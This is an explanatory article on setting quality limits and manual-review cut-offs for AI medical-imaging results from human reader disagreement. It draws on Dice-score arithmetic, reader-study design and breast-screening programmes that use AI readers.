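# Using disagreement between human readers to decide which AI results in medical imaging need manual review

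## What is flagged for review, and why the cut-off is tied to human disagreement

Hospitals and research groups use machine-learning models to outline organs and tumours on medical scans, take measurements, and sort scans into normal and abnormal. They cannot check every result by hand, so one approach is to estimate the quality of each result and flag it for manual review if the estimate falls below the level at which human readers agree with each other. A reader, also called an observer, rater or annotator, is a trained person who interprets or outlines medical images. Readers who look at the same images independently differ somewhat, and the size of that difference is called inter-observer variability, or reader disagreement.

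The method comes mostly from work on segmentation, which means marking the pixels (or voxels, in 3D images) that belong to a structure such as a kidney tumour. The marked region is called a mask. Much of the reasoning also applies to measurements and diagnoses, and breast screening programmes already send cases for further review when two readers disagree.

### From a new scan to a decision

Suppose a surgeon wants to know the volume of a kidney tumour, and a model outlines the tumour on a computed tomography (CT) scan. Nobody has outlined this tumour by hand, so there is no human outline to compare with the model's outline (its mask), and the mask comes with no warning if it is wrong. Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI in the Loop* that the usual type of segmentation model returns a mask for any properly formatted input. A model trained only on CT would still draw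 an outline on a magnetic resonance (MR) image.

During development, developers test a model on scans that have a reference mask, meaning a human mask, or a consensus of several, that they treat as correct. A new patient's scan has no reference mask, so software has to use an agreement signal, a number that is available without one and should track the true quality of the model's mask. Many such signals come from an ensemble, a set of models for the same task whose outputs software can combine and compare. If five models draw nearly the same tumour, the outline is probably sound, but if they draw five different tumours, most of them must be wrong. Other signals include reverse classification accuracy, which fits a new model to the mask in question and tests that model on scans with known outlines.

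The software then compares the signal with a flagging cut-off. If the signal is below the cut-off, a person reviews the case. Otherwise, the hospital accepts the outline without review. The review rate is the share of cases that a person reviews, and the coverage is the rest. If a person reviews 20 of 100 scans, the review rate is 20% and the coverage is 80%. Some of the 80 accepted outlines may still be bad, and these make up the residual error. (Some papers instead measure residual error as the average loss of quality among accepted cases.) All these figures can change under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it now receives, for example after the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a new patient group.

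### The Dice score

The most common measure of how well two masks match is the Dice score. For masks A and B it is

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the number of pixels in A and |A∩B| is the number that A and B share. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). In the small grid below, R marks pixels that only the reader included, M marks pixels that only the model included, and B marks pixels that both included.

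```
.  .  .  .  .
R  B  B  M  .
R  B  B  M  .
R  B  B  M  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Each mask has nine pixels and they share six, so the Dice score is 2 × 6 / (9 + 9) = 0.67. The model's mask has the right shape and size but is one column too far to the right. With the same one-column error on a ten-by-ten square, the masks share 90 of their 100 pixels and the score is 0.90. A fixed Dice limit is therefore much harder to meet for small structures than for large ones. The score is also undefined when both masks are empty, because the formula divides zero by zero, so researchers have to choose a score for that case by convention.

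### The quality limit and the flagging cut-off

The same formula serves for several comparisons, and the resulting numbers look alike although they measure different things.

| Masks compared | What the score measures | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reference mask | True quality | Only in tests |
| Model and another model | Agreement signal | On every new scan |
| Reader and another reader | Reader agreement | On scans that several readers have outlined |

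The quality limit is a threshold on a result's true quality, which is measured by comparing the model's mask with the reference mask. Results below the limit, for example a Dice score of 0.90, count as bad. The flagging cut-off is a threshold on the agreement signal and determines which cases a person sees. In daily use the software can apply only the cut-off, because the true quality is unknown.

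Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, use one cut-off to define a failure and another to decide what to flag. They had one model outline polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel) on 1,223 colonoscopy images, and counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score against the reference was below 0.50. They then compared the outlines with those of a second, independently trained model, and flagged those where agreement fell below the cut-off that best balanced missed failures against false alarms. This caught 89% of the failures, and 76% of the flagged outlines were failures. They chose the cut-off on the same images they used to measure these rates, so the rates would probably be somewhat worse on a hospital's own patients.

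Raising the quality limit makes more outlines count as poor, even though the outlines themselves stay the same. In *Beyond Ground Truth*, Mim (2026) had a model outline teeth on 500 dental X-rays. With a limit of 0.60, 110 of the outlines counted as poor, compared with 187 at 0.70 and 343 at 0.80. The flagging cut-off instead determines which outlines a person reviews. Raising it sends more poor outlines to review, but also more good ones.

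Gottlich and colleagues, who worked on kidney tumours, used the same cut-off for agreement between models and for true quality. They derived the cut-off for each scan type, 0.90 for CT and 0.825 for MR, from published figures on agreement between human readers. A single number may not suit both uses. Models trained on the same scans tend to make the same mistakes, so two of them might agree at 0.95 on an outline whose true Dice score is 0.80. A hospital therefore has to check, on scans with reference masks, whether the level of agreement between models matches the true Dice score.

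### Why human disagreement might set the limit

Many studies use a round number as the cut-off. Gupta and Singla followed earlier literature in using 0.50, and Mim did the same with 0.70. A round number makes studies easier to compare but ignores how hard the task is. A cut-off of 0.70 is lax for kidney tumours on CT if human readers agree at about 0.90, but strict for the lung lesions of COVID-19, where Fournel, Bartoli and colleagues measured an average agreement of only 0.68 among radiologists (*Difficulty Estimation for Image-Specific Medical Image Segmentation Quality Control*).

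One reason to use reader agreement instead is that the reference mask is often one reader's opinion. Fournel and colleagues had outlines from three radiologists on 7,740 CT slices and used those of the most experienced as the reference. That radiologist had five years of practice, and the other two had three years each. Choosing another radiologist's outlines would have changed a model's scores without any change to the model. On this view, a Dice score of 0.90 measures agreement with one person's drawing of the lesion rather than with its true edge.

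High agreement between readers does not prove that they are accurate, because they can all miss the same true edge or diagnosis. Outlines rarely get a later check that would expose a shared mistake, but cancer screening results do. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI tool used in Scotland alongside the two people who routinely read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The tool's warnings led to 11 cancer diagnoses among women whom the routine process had not recalled for tests. Four of these cases had already gone to a further review called arbitration. The other seven had not, which means that both readers had passed the scans as normal, independently or jointly. Retrospective evidence from a Swiss programme points the same way, though it is less reliable because hindsight helps the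 reviewer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists judged the previous screening to have potentially missed 31.1% of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

Suppose a model's mask scores 0.90 against reader A's mask, and reader B's mask also scores 0.90 against reader A's. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which came from the model, so they would have no grounds for calling one an error and the other a difference of opinion. If readers typically agree at 0.90, then a score of 0.90 cannot show that the model is at fault for falling short of 1.

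Average agreement describes a typical image but hides the differences between easy and difficult cases. In the data of Fournel and colleagues, the average was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This included colleagues' outlines and a second attempt by the reference radiologist two weeks later. Agreement was 0.85 for one patient and 0.56 for another. With a single limit of 0.68, an outline scoring 0.70 would pass for the first patient, even though radiologists do far better, and one scoring 0.60 would be rejected for the second, even though radiologists do slightly worse.

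The remaining premise is that medical care already tolerates disagreement between readers. If one person outlines each tumour, the outline depends on who is on duty, because a colleague would have drawn it a little differently. When a model's outline differs from a reader's by no more than readers differ from each other, the patient risks no larger a deviation than they would have without the model.

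One objection is that an error within the tolerated range can still be harmful. If the model's mask lies entirely inside the reference mask, the ratio of their volumes is Dice / (2 − Dice). At a Dice score of 0.90, the ratio is 0.90 / 1.10 = 0.82, so the outline can leave out 18% of the tumour and still be at the limit. At 0.825, it can leave out 30%. A model can also cut the same edge short in every patient, whereas readers may err in different directions from one patient to the next.

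This objection suggests basing the limit on the harm of an error, meaning how large an error must be before it changes a treatment, rather than on how much readers differ. That size depends on how clinicians use the outline, since an error that hardly matters for tracking a tumour's volume could matter a great deal for aiming radiation at it. Breast screening offers an example of the figures needed to set such a limit. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, Vejborg (2026), who heads the screening programme around Copenhagen, equates one diagnostic work-up, with a clinical examination, ultrasound and possibly a needle biopsy, to 30 to 50 single readings. At 40 readings each, 25 extra work-ups would cancel out a saving of 1,000 readings. These figures count only staff effort. A full account would also include the anxiety of a false alarm and, far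 more importantly, the harm of a missed cancer.

Of the three premises, the one about what a test can detect seems the strongest. It is a good reason not to set the quality limit much above the level of reader agreement, because the reference mask is not precise enough to support a stricter limit. It is a weaker reason to think that everything above the limit is safe to use, and it does not apply directly to the flagging cut-off, which is set on a different number.

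### Double reading of mammograms

In breast screening, disagreement between readers already decides which cases get a further look. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes two local rules for what happens next. Some centres send a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree, while others send every case in which at least one reader wanted a recall. Some programmes elsewhere hold a consensus meeting instead. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one in which the two readers discuss the case with a programme director.

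Double reading resembles the flagging of outlines, but its reviews are triggered by disagreement between two people who have both read the woman's scan. When a hospital flags outlines, readers have usually never seen the scan in question. Their disagreement on earlier scans sets the cut-off, and disagreement between models on the new scan triggers the review. Double reading therefore requires a second human reading for every patient, which automatic flagging is meant to avoid.

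The two readings are also not always independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five NHS screening services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Disagreement rates from such services probably understate how much readers would differ if each worked alone.

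### When AI is one of the readers

Disagreements tend to increase when AI replaces the second reader. Warren and colleagues tested this on past scans from 45,602 women at two London centres, with 22 readers arbitrating as they would in practice. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the arbitration rate rose from 3.9% with two human readers to 9.4% with one human and the AI tool. At the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. The AI tool still reduced work overall because it removed nearly half of the initial readings. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Similarly, in Kelly and colleagues' simulation across their five services, initial readings fell by 46.4% and arbitration readings rose by 60.3%.

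The extra arbitrations were mostly useful. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that the AI tool had wrongly proposed, but they also overruled it in 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In some of these women the tool was right only by chance, since it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position.

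Eye screening shows that how often two human readers disagree is a poor guide to how often a human and an AI tool will disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* compares both kinds of pair on photographs of the back of the eye. For age-related macular degeneration, two humans disagreed on 5.7% to 10.3% of images, similar to the 6.8% to 11.2% for a human and the AI tool. For blocked retinal veins, two humans disagreed on only 0.2% to 0.3% of images, compared with 7.3% for a human and the AI tool.

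The rate can also jump when a tool moves from old scans to new ones. Kelly and colleagues set their AI tool's threshold on scans from 2016, then ran it in 2023 at two services without affecting anyone's care. It marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the tool's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, many of the extra recalls would have gone to arbitrators.

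Other programmes use AI in addition to two human readers. In the Scottish evaluation, de Vries and colleagues sent a scan for extra review whenever the AI tool proposed a recall and routine double reading did not. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women, or 12.4%. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, 11 of whom had cancer. The review took no more than half a minute in 63% of cases.

Reviewers treat a disagreement differently depending on whether a radiologist or the AI tool flagged the scan. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports on a Swedish trial of 54,991 women in which every scan flagged by either of two radiologists or the AI tool went to a consensus discussion. The discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI tool alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those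 flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI tool. Selection partly explains this gap, because a group that recalls only the most suspicious of the AI tool's cases will find cancer in a larger share of the women it recalls. Among all the women flagged, the difference is smaller, at about two to one, with 19 cancers in 1,886 women for the AI tool alone and 9 in 1,858 for one radiologist alone.

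In Germany's programme, too, the share of suspicious scans that led to a cancer diagnosis depended on whether the radiologist or the AI tool raised the suspicion. The tool labels some scans as normal, and its "safety net" warns radiologists when they are about to pass a scan it rates as suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 260,739 examinations in its AI group. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans to consensus although the tool had labelled them normal, and 20 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. The safety net was triggered for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted the warning for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those led to a diagnosis.

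The AI tool can also decide how many people read a scan. In the Copenhagen region, it acts as first reader for women it scores as low risk, and one radiologist acts as second reader. If they disagree, the case goes on a consensus list. Vejborg stresses that a radiologist always makes the decision. Two radiologists read all other scans. Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, the low-risk route covered 67% of screenings. Sweden's MASAI trial also reserved double reading for higher-risk scans. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that consensus meetings in the trial were about as common with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%).

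England began a much larger comparison, the EDITH trial, in November 2026. It is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, lists three arms: AI in place of the second reader, AI for triage, and the current double reading. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), one expert checks the images in the triage arm if the AI tool rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two check them if it is high. In every arm, a person reads each image, and people make the final decision through arbitration.

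## Measuring how much readers disagree

To base a quality limit on human disagreement, a hospital first has to measure that disagreement with a reader study, in which several readers outline or assess the same scans and someone compares the results. Small changes in who takes part and which scans they see can move the resulting limit by 0.1 or more on the Dice scale.

### Designing the reader study

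The scans should come from the hospital that will use the model, in roughly the mix that the model will receive, including the hard scans that published studies often leave out. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation for Magnetic Resonance Guided* (2024) excludes some patients from its agreement figures because the readers' outlines differed so much that only the senior reader's was kept. In *An alternative approach to contrast-enhanced imaging*, two radiologists outlined 37 Wilms tumours, a kidney cancer of childhood, and their outlines clearly did not match for eight of them. The average overlap of 88% covers only the other 29. If the eight had overlapped by 50%, the average for all 37 would have been 80%.

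Three readers is a sensible minimum. *RIDGE* (Maleki, Moy et al., 2024), a checklist for segmentation studies, gives at least three independent experts as the usual expectation and mentions studies with more than ten. Even three may be too few. *Radiomics feature reproducibility under inter-rater variability in segmentations of CT images* (Haarburger, Müller-Franzes et al., 2020) cites earlier work on CT lesions that needed more than three readers to capture the full range of plausible outlines. The readers should also be the people who would otherwise do the job, since a limit based on students' readings is a poor guide for consultants.

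All readers need the same written protocol, which should settle questions such as whether a cyst at the tumour's edge belongs to the tumour and which image to use when the scan contains several. A few practice cases help expose misunderstandings. For *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025), three students practised on eight scans from three patients, then outlined the test scans under the original readers' protocol. The researchers compared each student's outlines with the original ones, not with the other two students', so their figure measures how far a new reader departs from the reference.

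Readers should not see each other's outlines or the model's, since either could sway them. Drawing software can also create agreement when it proposes an edge and both readers accept it. Maleki and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether readers drew their outlines by hand or corrected a computer's draft.

Having each reader outline some scans again after a few weeks is also useful. In *Myeloid response evaluated by noninvasive CT imaging predicts post-surgical survival*, a study of liver cancer, repeated outlines by the same reader had an average Dice score of about 0.95, compared with 0.86 for outlines by two different readers. Most of the disagreement between readers came from different ideas about where the tumour ends rather than from each reader's own inconsistency. A better protocol might reduce those differences.

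### From pairwise scores to a confidence interval

For each scan, the researcher computes a Dice score for every pair of readers, which means three scores for three readers and ten for five. The researcher then averages the scores within each scan and averages those results across scans to get the mean pairwise Dice.

Müller, Farag and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Wilms’ Tumor in Multi-Sequence MRI Data*, had five people outline tumours on 28 MR scans from 17 children, half of the scans from before chemotherapy and half from after it. After chemotherapy, when the tumour is hard to see, the pairs agreed as follows:

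| | Radiologist 1 | Physician | Medical student | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.63 | | | |
| Medical student | 0.83 | 0.65 | | |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.80 | |
| Oncologist | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A study with only two readers would have produced one of these ten numbers. The hospital would have concluded that readers agree at 0.63 if it had used the first radiologist and the physician, or at 0.89 if it had used the second radiologist and the oncologist.

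The choice of scans adds further uncertainty, which a confidence interval can express. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with other patients:

1. From the n patients in the study, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean pairwise Dice for this new set.
3. Repeat this many times. *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* (2022) uses 15,000 repetitions.
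4. Sort the means. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

Resampling should draw patients rather than images, because two scans of one patient tend to be similarly easy or hard. In *Observer Choice and Threshold Selection in Retinal Vessel Segmentation*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had photographs of both eyes of 14 children, so they resampled the children rather than the 28 photographs.

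A quick approximation of the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × SD / √n, where SD is the standard deviation between scans and n is the number of scans. *How precise are performance estimates* found it very close to the bootstrap interval on its own data. Müller and colleagues report a mean of 0.78 after chemotherapy, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If that standard deviation describes the spread between their 14 scans, the interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.91, which is too wide to choose between a strict limit and a lax one.

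The confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of patients, so halving its width takes four times as many. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin is ±0.04 for 25 patients, ±0.02 for 100 and ±0.01 for 400. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such intervals contain the true value, using 24 segmentation and classification tasks. A reliable interval needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and how researchers average it. The paper studied model scores, but the same statistics apply to reader scores.

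Resampling patients doesn't account for the uncertainty from which readers take part. If three of a hospital's twelve radiologists take part, the interval describes how those three would agree on other patients, not how the other nine would. A simple check is to drop each reader in turn and see how much the mean agreement changes. When Müller and colleagues dropped the physician, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on scans taken after chemotherapy and stayed at 0.87 on scans taken before it.

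### Which number to use as the limit

The mean is the most common choice, but it is strict enough to reject many of the readers' own outlines. Haarburger and colleagues compared outlines of lung nodules by four readers and found a median Dice score of 0.87, with the middle half of the scores between 0.80 and 0.91. If one reader's outline served as the reference for another's, a quality limit of 0.87 would therefore mark half of the outlines as bad, and a limit of 0.80 would mark a quarter.

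A low percentile, such as the 10th, is better for flagging because human outlines rarely score below it. However, it depends on few scans: in a study of 30 patients, only three lie below the 10th percentile, and replacing one of them could shift the limit noticeably.

Another option is to base the limit on the reader who agrees least with the others. The argument for this is that the hospital already accepts that person's outlines without a check. In the table above, the physician's four scores average 0.64, while the other readers' averages lie between 0.77 and 0.80. But the limit then depends on a single person, and it tends to fall as more readers join the study, because each new reader might agree even less with the others. The physician's scores also had standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.37, which suggests that some outlines missed the tumour almost entirely while others were fine. If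 so, a limit of 0.64 would reflect a few large errors more than ordinary differences of opinion.

The limit should also come from the same kind of comparison as the model's score. Müller and colleagues merged the five outlines of each scan into a consensus with STAPLE, an algorithm that gives more weight to readers it estimates to be more reliable. On scans taken before chemotherapy, readers scored 0.93 against this consensus but 0.87 against each other, partly because each reader's own outline had gone into the consensus. If a model is tested against a consensus mask, the limit should come from comparing each reader with a consensus too, ideally one that leaves out that reader's own outline.

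### Comparing a model with several readers

When several readers have outlined the test scans, a researcher can relate the model's disagreement directly to theirs. Hänsch, Chlebus and colleagues (2022), in *Improving automatic liver tumor segmentation in late-phase MRI using multi-model training*, did so with a score that Moltz had proposed. If M is the mean Dice between the model and each reader, and H is the mean Dice between readers, then

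score = 1 − 0.1 × (1 − M) / (1 − H)

with negative values set to zero. The fraction divides the model's discrepancy by the readers' discrepancy. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0.9, so a score of 0.9 or more means that the model agrees with the readers at least as well as they agree with each other.

Hänsch and colleagues had three readers outline liver tumours in 19 test patients. The readers agreed at 0.781 on average, and the model agreed with them at 0.738. The model's discrepancy is therefore 0.262, which is 1.2 times the readers' 0.219 and gives a score of 0.88. The researchers instead computed the score for each patient and then averaged, which gave 0.873, just below the human level. If the readers had agreed at 0.95, the same model would have had 5.2 times their discrepancy and a score of 0.48.

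Like every limit of this kind, the score makes the model look better when readers are careless. It can also hide poor tumour detection, which matters more than the outline's exact edge. On the F1-score for detection, which combines missed tumours and false alarms, the same model scored 0.59, while the readers scored 0.76 against each other.

Xu and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on which reader supplies the reference. They used retinal photographs in which two observers had traced the blood vessels. The two sets of tracings had an average Dice score of 0.777 against each other. The observers marked similar amounts, 6.9% and 6.6% of the pixels, but disagreed on more than a third of the pixels that either had marked. The researchers trained a model on the first observer's tracings. Its masks had a Dice score of 0.737 against the first observer's tracings and 0.711 against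 the second's.

A model scores each pixel, and a threshold turns those scores into a mask. Xu and colleagues tried to make the result fairer by choosing a threshold that suited both observers. This changed the threshold in 19 of 21 training runs, but the lower of the two Dice scores barely changed (0.705 and 0.704). Choosing the threshold to suit the second observer did not close the gap between the scores either. The likely reasons are that the model had learned the first observer's style, or that the second observer's tracings are harder to match. The study is small, with 14 children and fairly simple models, but with a quality limit of 0.72, the model's average would have passed against one observer and failed against the other.

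### Where the Mayo Clinic's limits came from

Reader studies take time, so researchers often borrow a published figure. The limits that Gottlich and colleagues used for kidney tumours at the Mayo Clinic, 0.825 for MR and 0.90 for CT, are an example of how a figure can change when it is borrowed.

The MR limit is the average of 0.87 and 0.78, the figures that Müller and colleagues report for Wilms tumours before and after chemotherapy. The Mayo Clinic's MR patients were adults, aged 20 to 88, who had surgery for kidney tumours. The 0.78 figure depends heavily on one reader, the physician, without whom the limit would be 0.85. The ten scores in the table for scans after chemotherapy average 0.76, not 0.78, and the paper does not explain the difference. Using only the scans from before chemotherapy would have given a limit of 0.87.

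The CT limit is the average of values from two other studies. One, by Haarburger and colleagues, covers tumours of the lung, liver and kidney, but its value of 0.87 is for lung nodules, the only one of its three datasets that several readers outlined. Each kidney scan had only one expert outline, so reader agreement could not be measured.

The other is *Effect of phase of enhancement on texture analysis in renal masses* (2021), in which two radiologists independently outlined 177 solid kidney masses. Gottlich and colleagues cite it for an "interobserver variability of 0.91–0.93" but don't name the measure. The 2021 paper's abstract gives no Dice score, but it reports an intraclass correlation of 0.55 to 0.73 for the radiologists' ratings of how uneven the tumours looked. Intraclass correlations and Dice scores both have a maximum of 1, but they measure different things, so averaging them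 would be meaningless.

In an earlier preprint of the Mayo Clinic study, Gottlich and colleagues give the same two limits but credit both to *Artificial Intelligence in Kidney Cancer*, a 2022 article by Rasmussen and colleagues. The journal version replaced that citation with the three studies above.

The limits of 0.825 and 0.90 may still be close to what a local reader study of kidney tumours would have found. But they are less certain than they look, and a reader who saw only "human agreement is 0.90" could not know that part of that figure came from lungs. Gottlich and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets they took these values from differ significantly from their own, and they advise others to run reader studies on their own task and data. A hospital that has to borrow a value in the meantime should at least check that it comes from the same organ, type of scan and patient group,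 and that it is a Dice score.

### Why Dice depends on size

Even a value from the right organ can mislead if the tumours differ in size. Suppose two readers outline a spherical tumour around the same centre, and one draws the radius 1 mm smaller than the other. For a larger radius of r millimetres, the Dice score is

Dice = 2(r − 1)³ / (r³ + (r − 1)³)

| Larger radius | Dice for a 1 mm difference |
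|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.68 |
| 10 mm | 0.84 |
| 20 mm | 0.92 |
| 30 mm | 0.95 |

The readers are equally precise in every row. For larger tumours, the Dice score drops by roughly 1.5 times the difference in radius divided by the radius, so doubling the radius halves the drop.

A fixed Dice limit therefore allows larger errors in radius for larger tumours. At a limit of 0.825, the smaller sphere's radius can be 11% less than the larger one's, a difference of 0.6 mm for a tumour of 5 mm radius and 3.3 mm for one of 30 mm. The tumours in Gottlich and colleagues' MR scans ranged from 0.01 mL to almost 12 litres, equivalent to spheres with radii of 1.3 mm and 142 mm. The same limit would allow an error of about 0.15 mm for the smallest, which is a tenth of a typical pixel's width in those scans, and 16 mm for the largest.

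A hospital can compute reader agreement separately for small, medium and large structures, though each group then has fewer scans and a wider confidence interval. It can also measure the distance between readers' outlines instead of their overlap.

### Tolerances in millimetres

Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, introduced a distance-based measure for radiotherapy, where a person corrects the model's outlines of healthy organs before treatment planning. The measure was designed to estimate how much of an outline this person would have to redraw. The ordinary Dice score is a poor guide to this, because an outline that is slightly too large all the way round can score well even though most of its edge needs correction, and an outline with one large bulge can score badly even though it is quick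 to fix.

Their surface Dice uses a tolerance, written τ, which is the largest distance between two surfaces that counts as a match:

surface Dice = (area of A's surface within τ of B's + area of B's surface within τ of A's) / (total area of both surfaces)

A value of 0.95 means that about 95% of the surface is acceptable and 5% needs redrawing. Nikolov and colleagues based the tolerance, τ, on reader disagreement. For each organ, they measured the distances between different oncologists' outlines on seven scans and set τ at the 95th percentile, so a larger distance is unusual between human outlines. On 24 test scans, the model came within five percentage points of experienced radiographers for 19 of 21 organs. It did worse on the brainstem and the right lens.

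Seven scans is a small sample for estimating a 95th percentile, and the tolerance grows if the experts are inconsistent. A tolerance can also be too large for a tiny structure. The cochlea, in the inner ear, has a volume of about 65 mm³, equal to that of a sphere with a 2.5 mm radius. With a tolerance of 3 mm, a dot at the centre of that sphere would get a perfect score.

Other studies set the tolerance at a round number, which has the same drawback as a round Dice limit. *Segment Anything Pancreas* (2026), which tests a model for planning radiotherapy for pancreatic cancer, reports surface Dice at 3 mm and 5 mm and states that these tolerances are not clinical acceptance thresholds.

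The average distance between two surfaces is a simpler alternative that is easy to report next to the Dice score. For *ReMIND*, a collection of brain tumour scans, two neurosurgical research fellows independently outlined ten tumours. Their outlines had a Dice score of 0.92 and an average distance of 0.68 mm for tumours that take up contrast agent, and 0.86 and 1.24 mm for those that do not. A surgeon can judge more easily whether a distance of 1.24 mm matters near a blood vessel than whether a Dice score of 0.86 does.

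### Limits of agreement for measurements

Often an outline is used only to obtain a measurement. Researchers can then express reader disagreement as limits of agreement, which Bland–Altman plots display. For each patient, the researcher subtracts one reader's measurement from the other's. The mean of these differences is the bias, which shows how much higher one reader measures than the other on average. The limits are the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and about 95% of differences fall between them if the differences follow a bell curve.

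The heart's ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat, is a good example. If the ventricle holds 143 mL when full and 60 mL after contracting, the ejection fraction is 83 / 143, or 58%. In *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks*, Bai, Sinclair and colleagues (2018) had three readers independently outline the hearts of 50 people, and compared a model with single readers on 600 others. They report the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the absolute differences, which don't show direction. If there is no bias, meaning the signed differences average zero, the SD of the signed differences is √(mean² + SD²). For readers 1 and 2, this is √(3.1² + 2.1²) = 3.7 percentage points. If the differences are also normally distributed, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 × 3.7 = 7.3 percentage points of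 zero.

| Pair | Mean absolute difference (SD), in percentage points | Limits of agreement without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Readers 1 and 2 | 3.1 (2.1) | ±7.3 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 3.0 (2.4) | ±7.5 |
| Readers 3 and 1 | 3.8 (1.8) | ±8.2 |
| Model and one reader | 3.2 (2.9) | ±8.5 |

A hospital could therefore count the model's ejection fraction as bad if it differs from a reader's by more than about 8 points. That is a wide margin, since one reader's 40% could be another's 33% or 47%. The same readers had Dice scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for the left ventricle, so outlines that overlap very well can still give clearly different measurements.

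The figures for readers 3 and 1 suggest a bias. Without one, absolute differences that average 3.8 would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, but the actual value is 1.8. In the extreme case where one reader always measured higher, the bias would be 3.8 points and the limits would run from 0.3 to 7.3. It is better to find out what the two readers do differently and correct the protocol than to widen the limit, which would build the bias into it.

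Many studies report an intraclass correlation instead, which is roughly the share of variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between patients. It is a poor basis for a limit because it rises when patients differ more, even if readers are no more precise. In the study of 37 Wilms tumours, the correlation between the two radiologists' measurements of tumour size rose only from 0.96 to 0.98 after they redrew the eight mismatched outlines.

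### Kappa for categories

When readers sort scans into categories, such as normal and suspicious, the simplest measure is the share of scans on which they agree. This can look impressive by chance alone. Suppose two readers each mark 50 of 1,000 mammograms as suspicious and 20 of these are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 920 that neither marked, which makes 94%. But two readers who each marked 5% of scans at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

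kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If readers agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Studies usually report kappa for categories and intraclass correlations for measurements. *Multiparametric MRI biomarkers in pediatric osteosarcoma*, a study of bone cancer in children, reports kappa values of 0.72 to 1.00 for categories such as the grade of dead tissue, and intraclass correlations of 0.73 to 0.92 for measurements such as tumour volume.

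Kappa depends on how common each category is, so a value from a hospital clinic, where many patients are ill, does not apply to screening, where few are. Kappa also measures agreement across a group of scans, since on a single scan two readers either agree or disagree. It can therefore help a hospital decide whether a model is good enough overall, but it cannot serve as a cut-off for flagging individual results.

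### Replacing a reader with the model

An interchangeability test measures whether disagreement would increase if the model replaced one reader. It works for outlines, measurements and categories. Several readers and the model assess the same scans. For each scan, the researcher subtracts the average disagreement between readers from the average disagreement between the model and the readers. The researcher then bootstraps the patients to get a confidence interval for the mean difference. The model passes if the whole interval lies below a margin the hospital chose in advance. Finding no statistically significant increase is not enough, because a study of ten scans would rarely show one even for a poor model.

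The ejection fractions from Bai and colleagues roughly illustrate the calculation. The typical difference (root mean square) was 3.9 points between two readers and 4.3 points between the model and a reader. Replacing a reader with the model would add about 0.4 points to the typical difference, which would satisfy a margin of 1 point if the confidence interval were narrow enough. This is not a proper test because the two figures come from different patients.

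For categorical results, disagreement is the share of scans on which two assessments differ. In the earlier eye-screening comparison, the AI tool would nearly pass on macular degeneration but clearly fail on blocked retinal veins.

A model that passes the test can still produce some very bad results, because the test uses averages. If a model scores a Dice of 0.90 on 98 scans and misses the tumour completely on two others, its mean Dice is still 0.88.

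## Choosing a signal for errors nobody has measured

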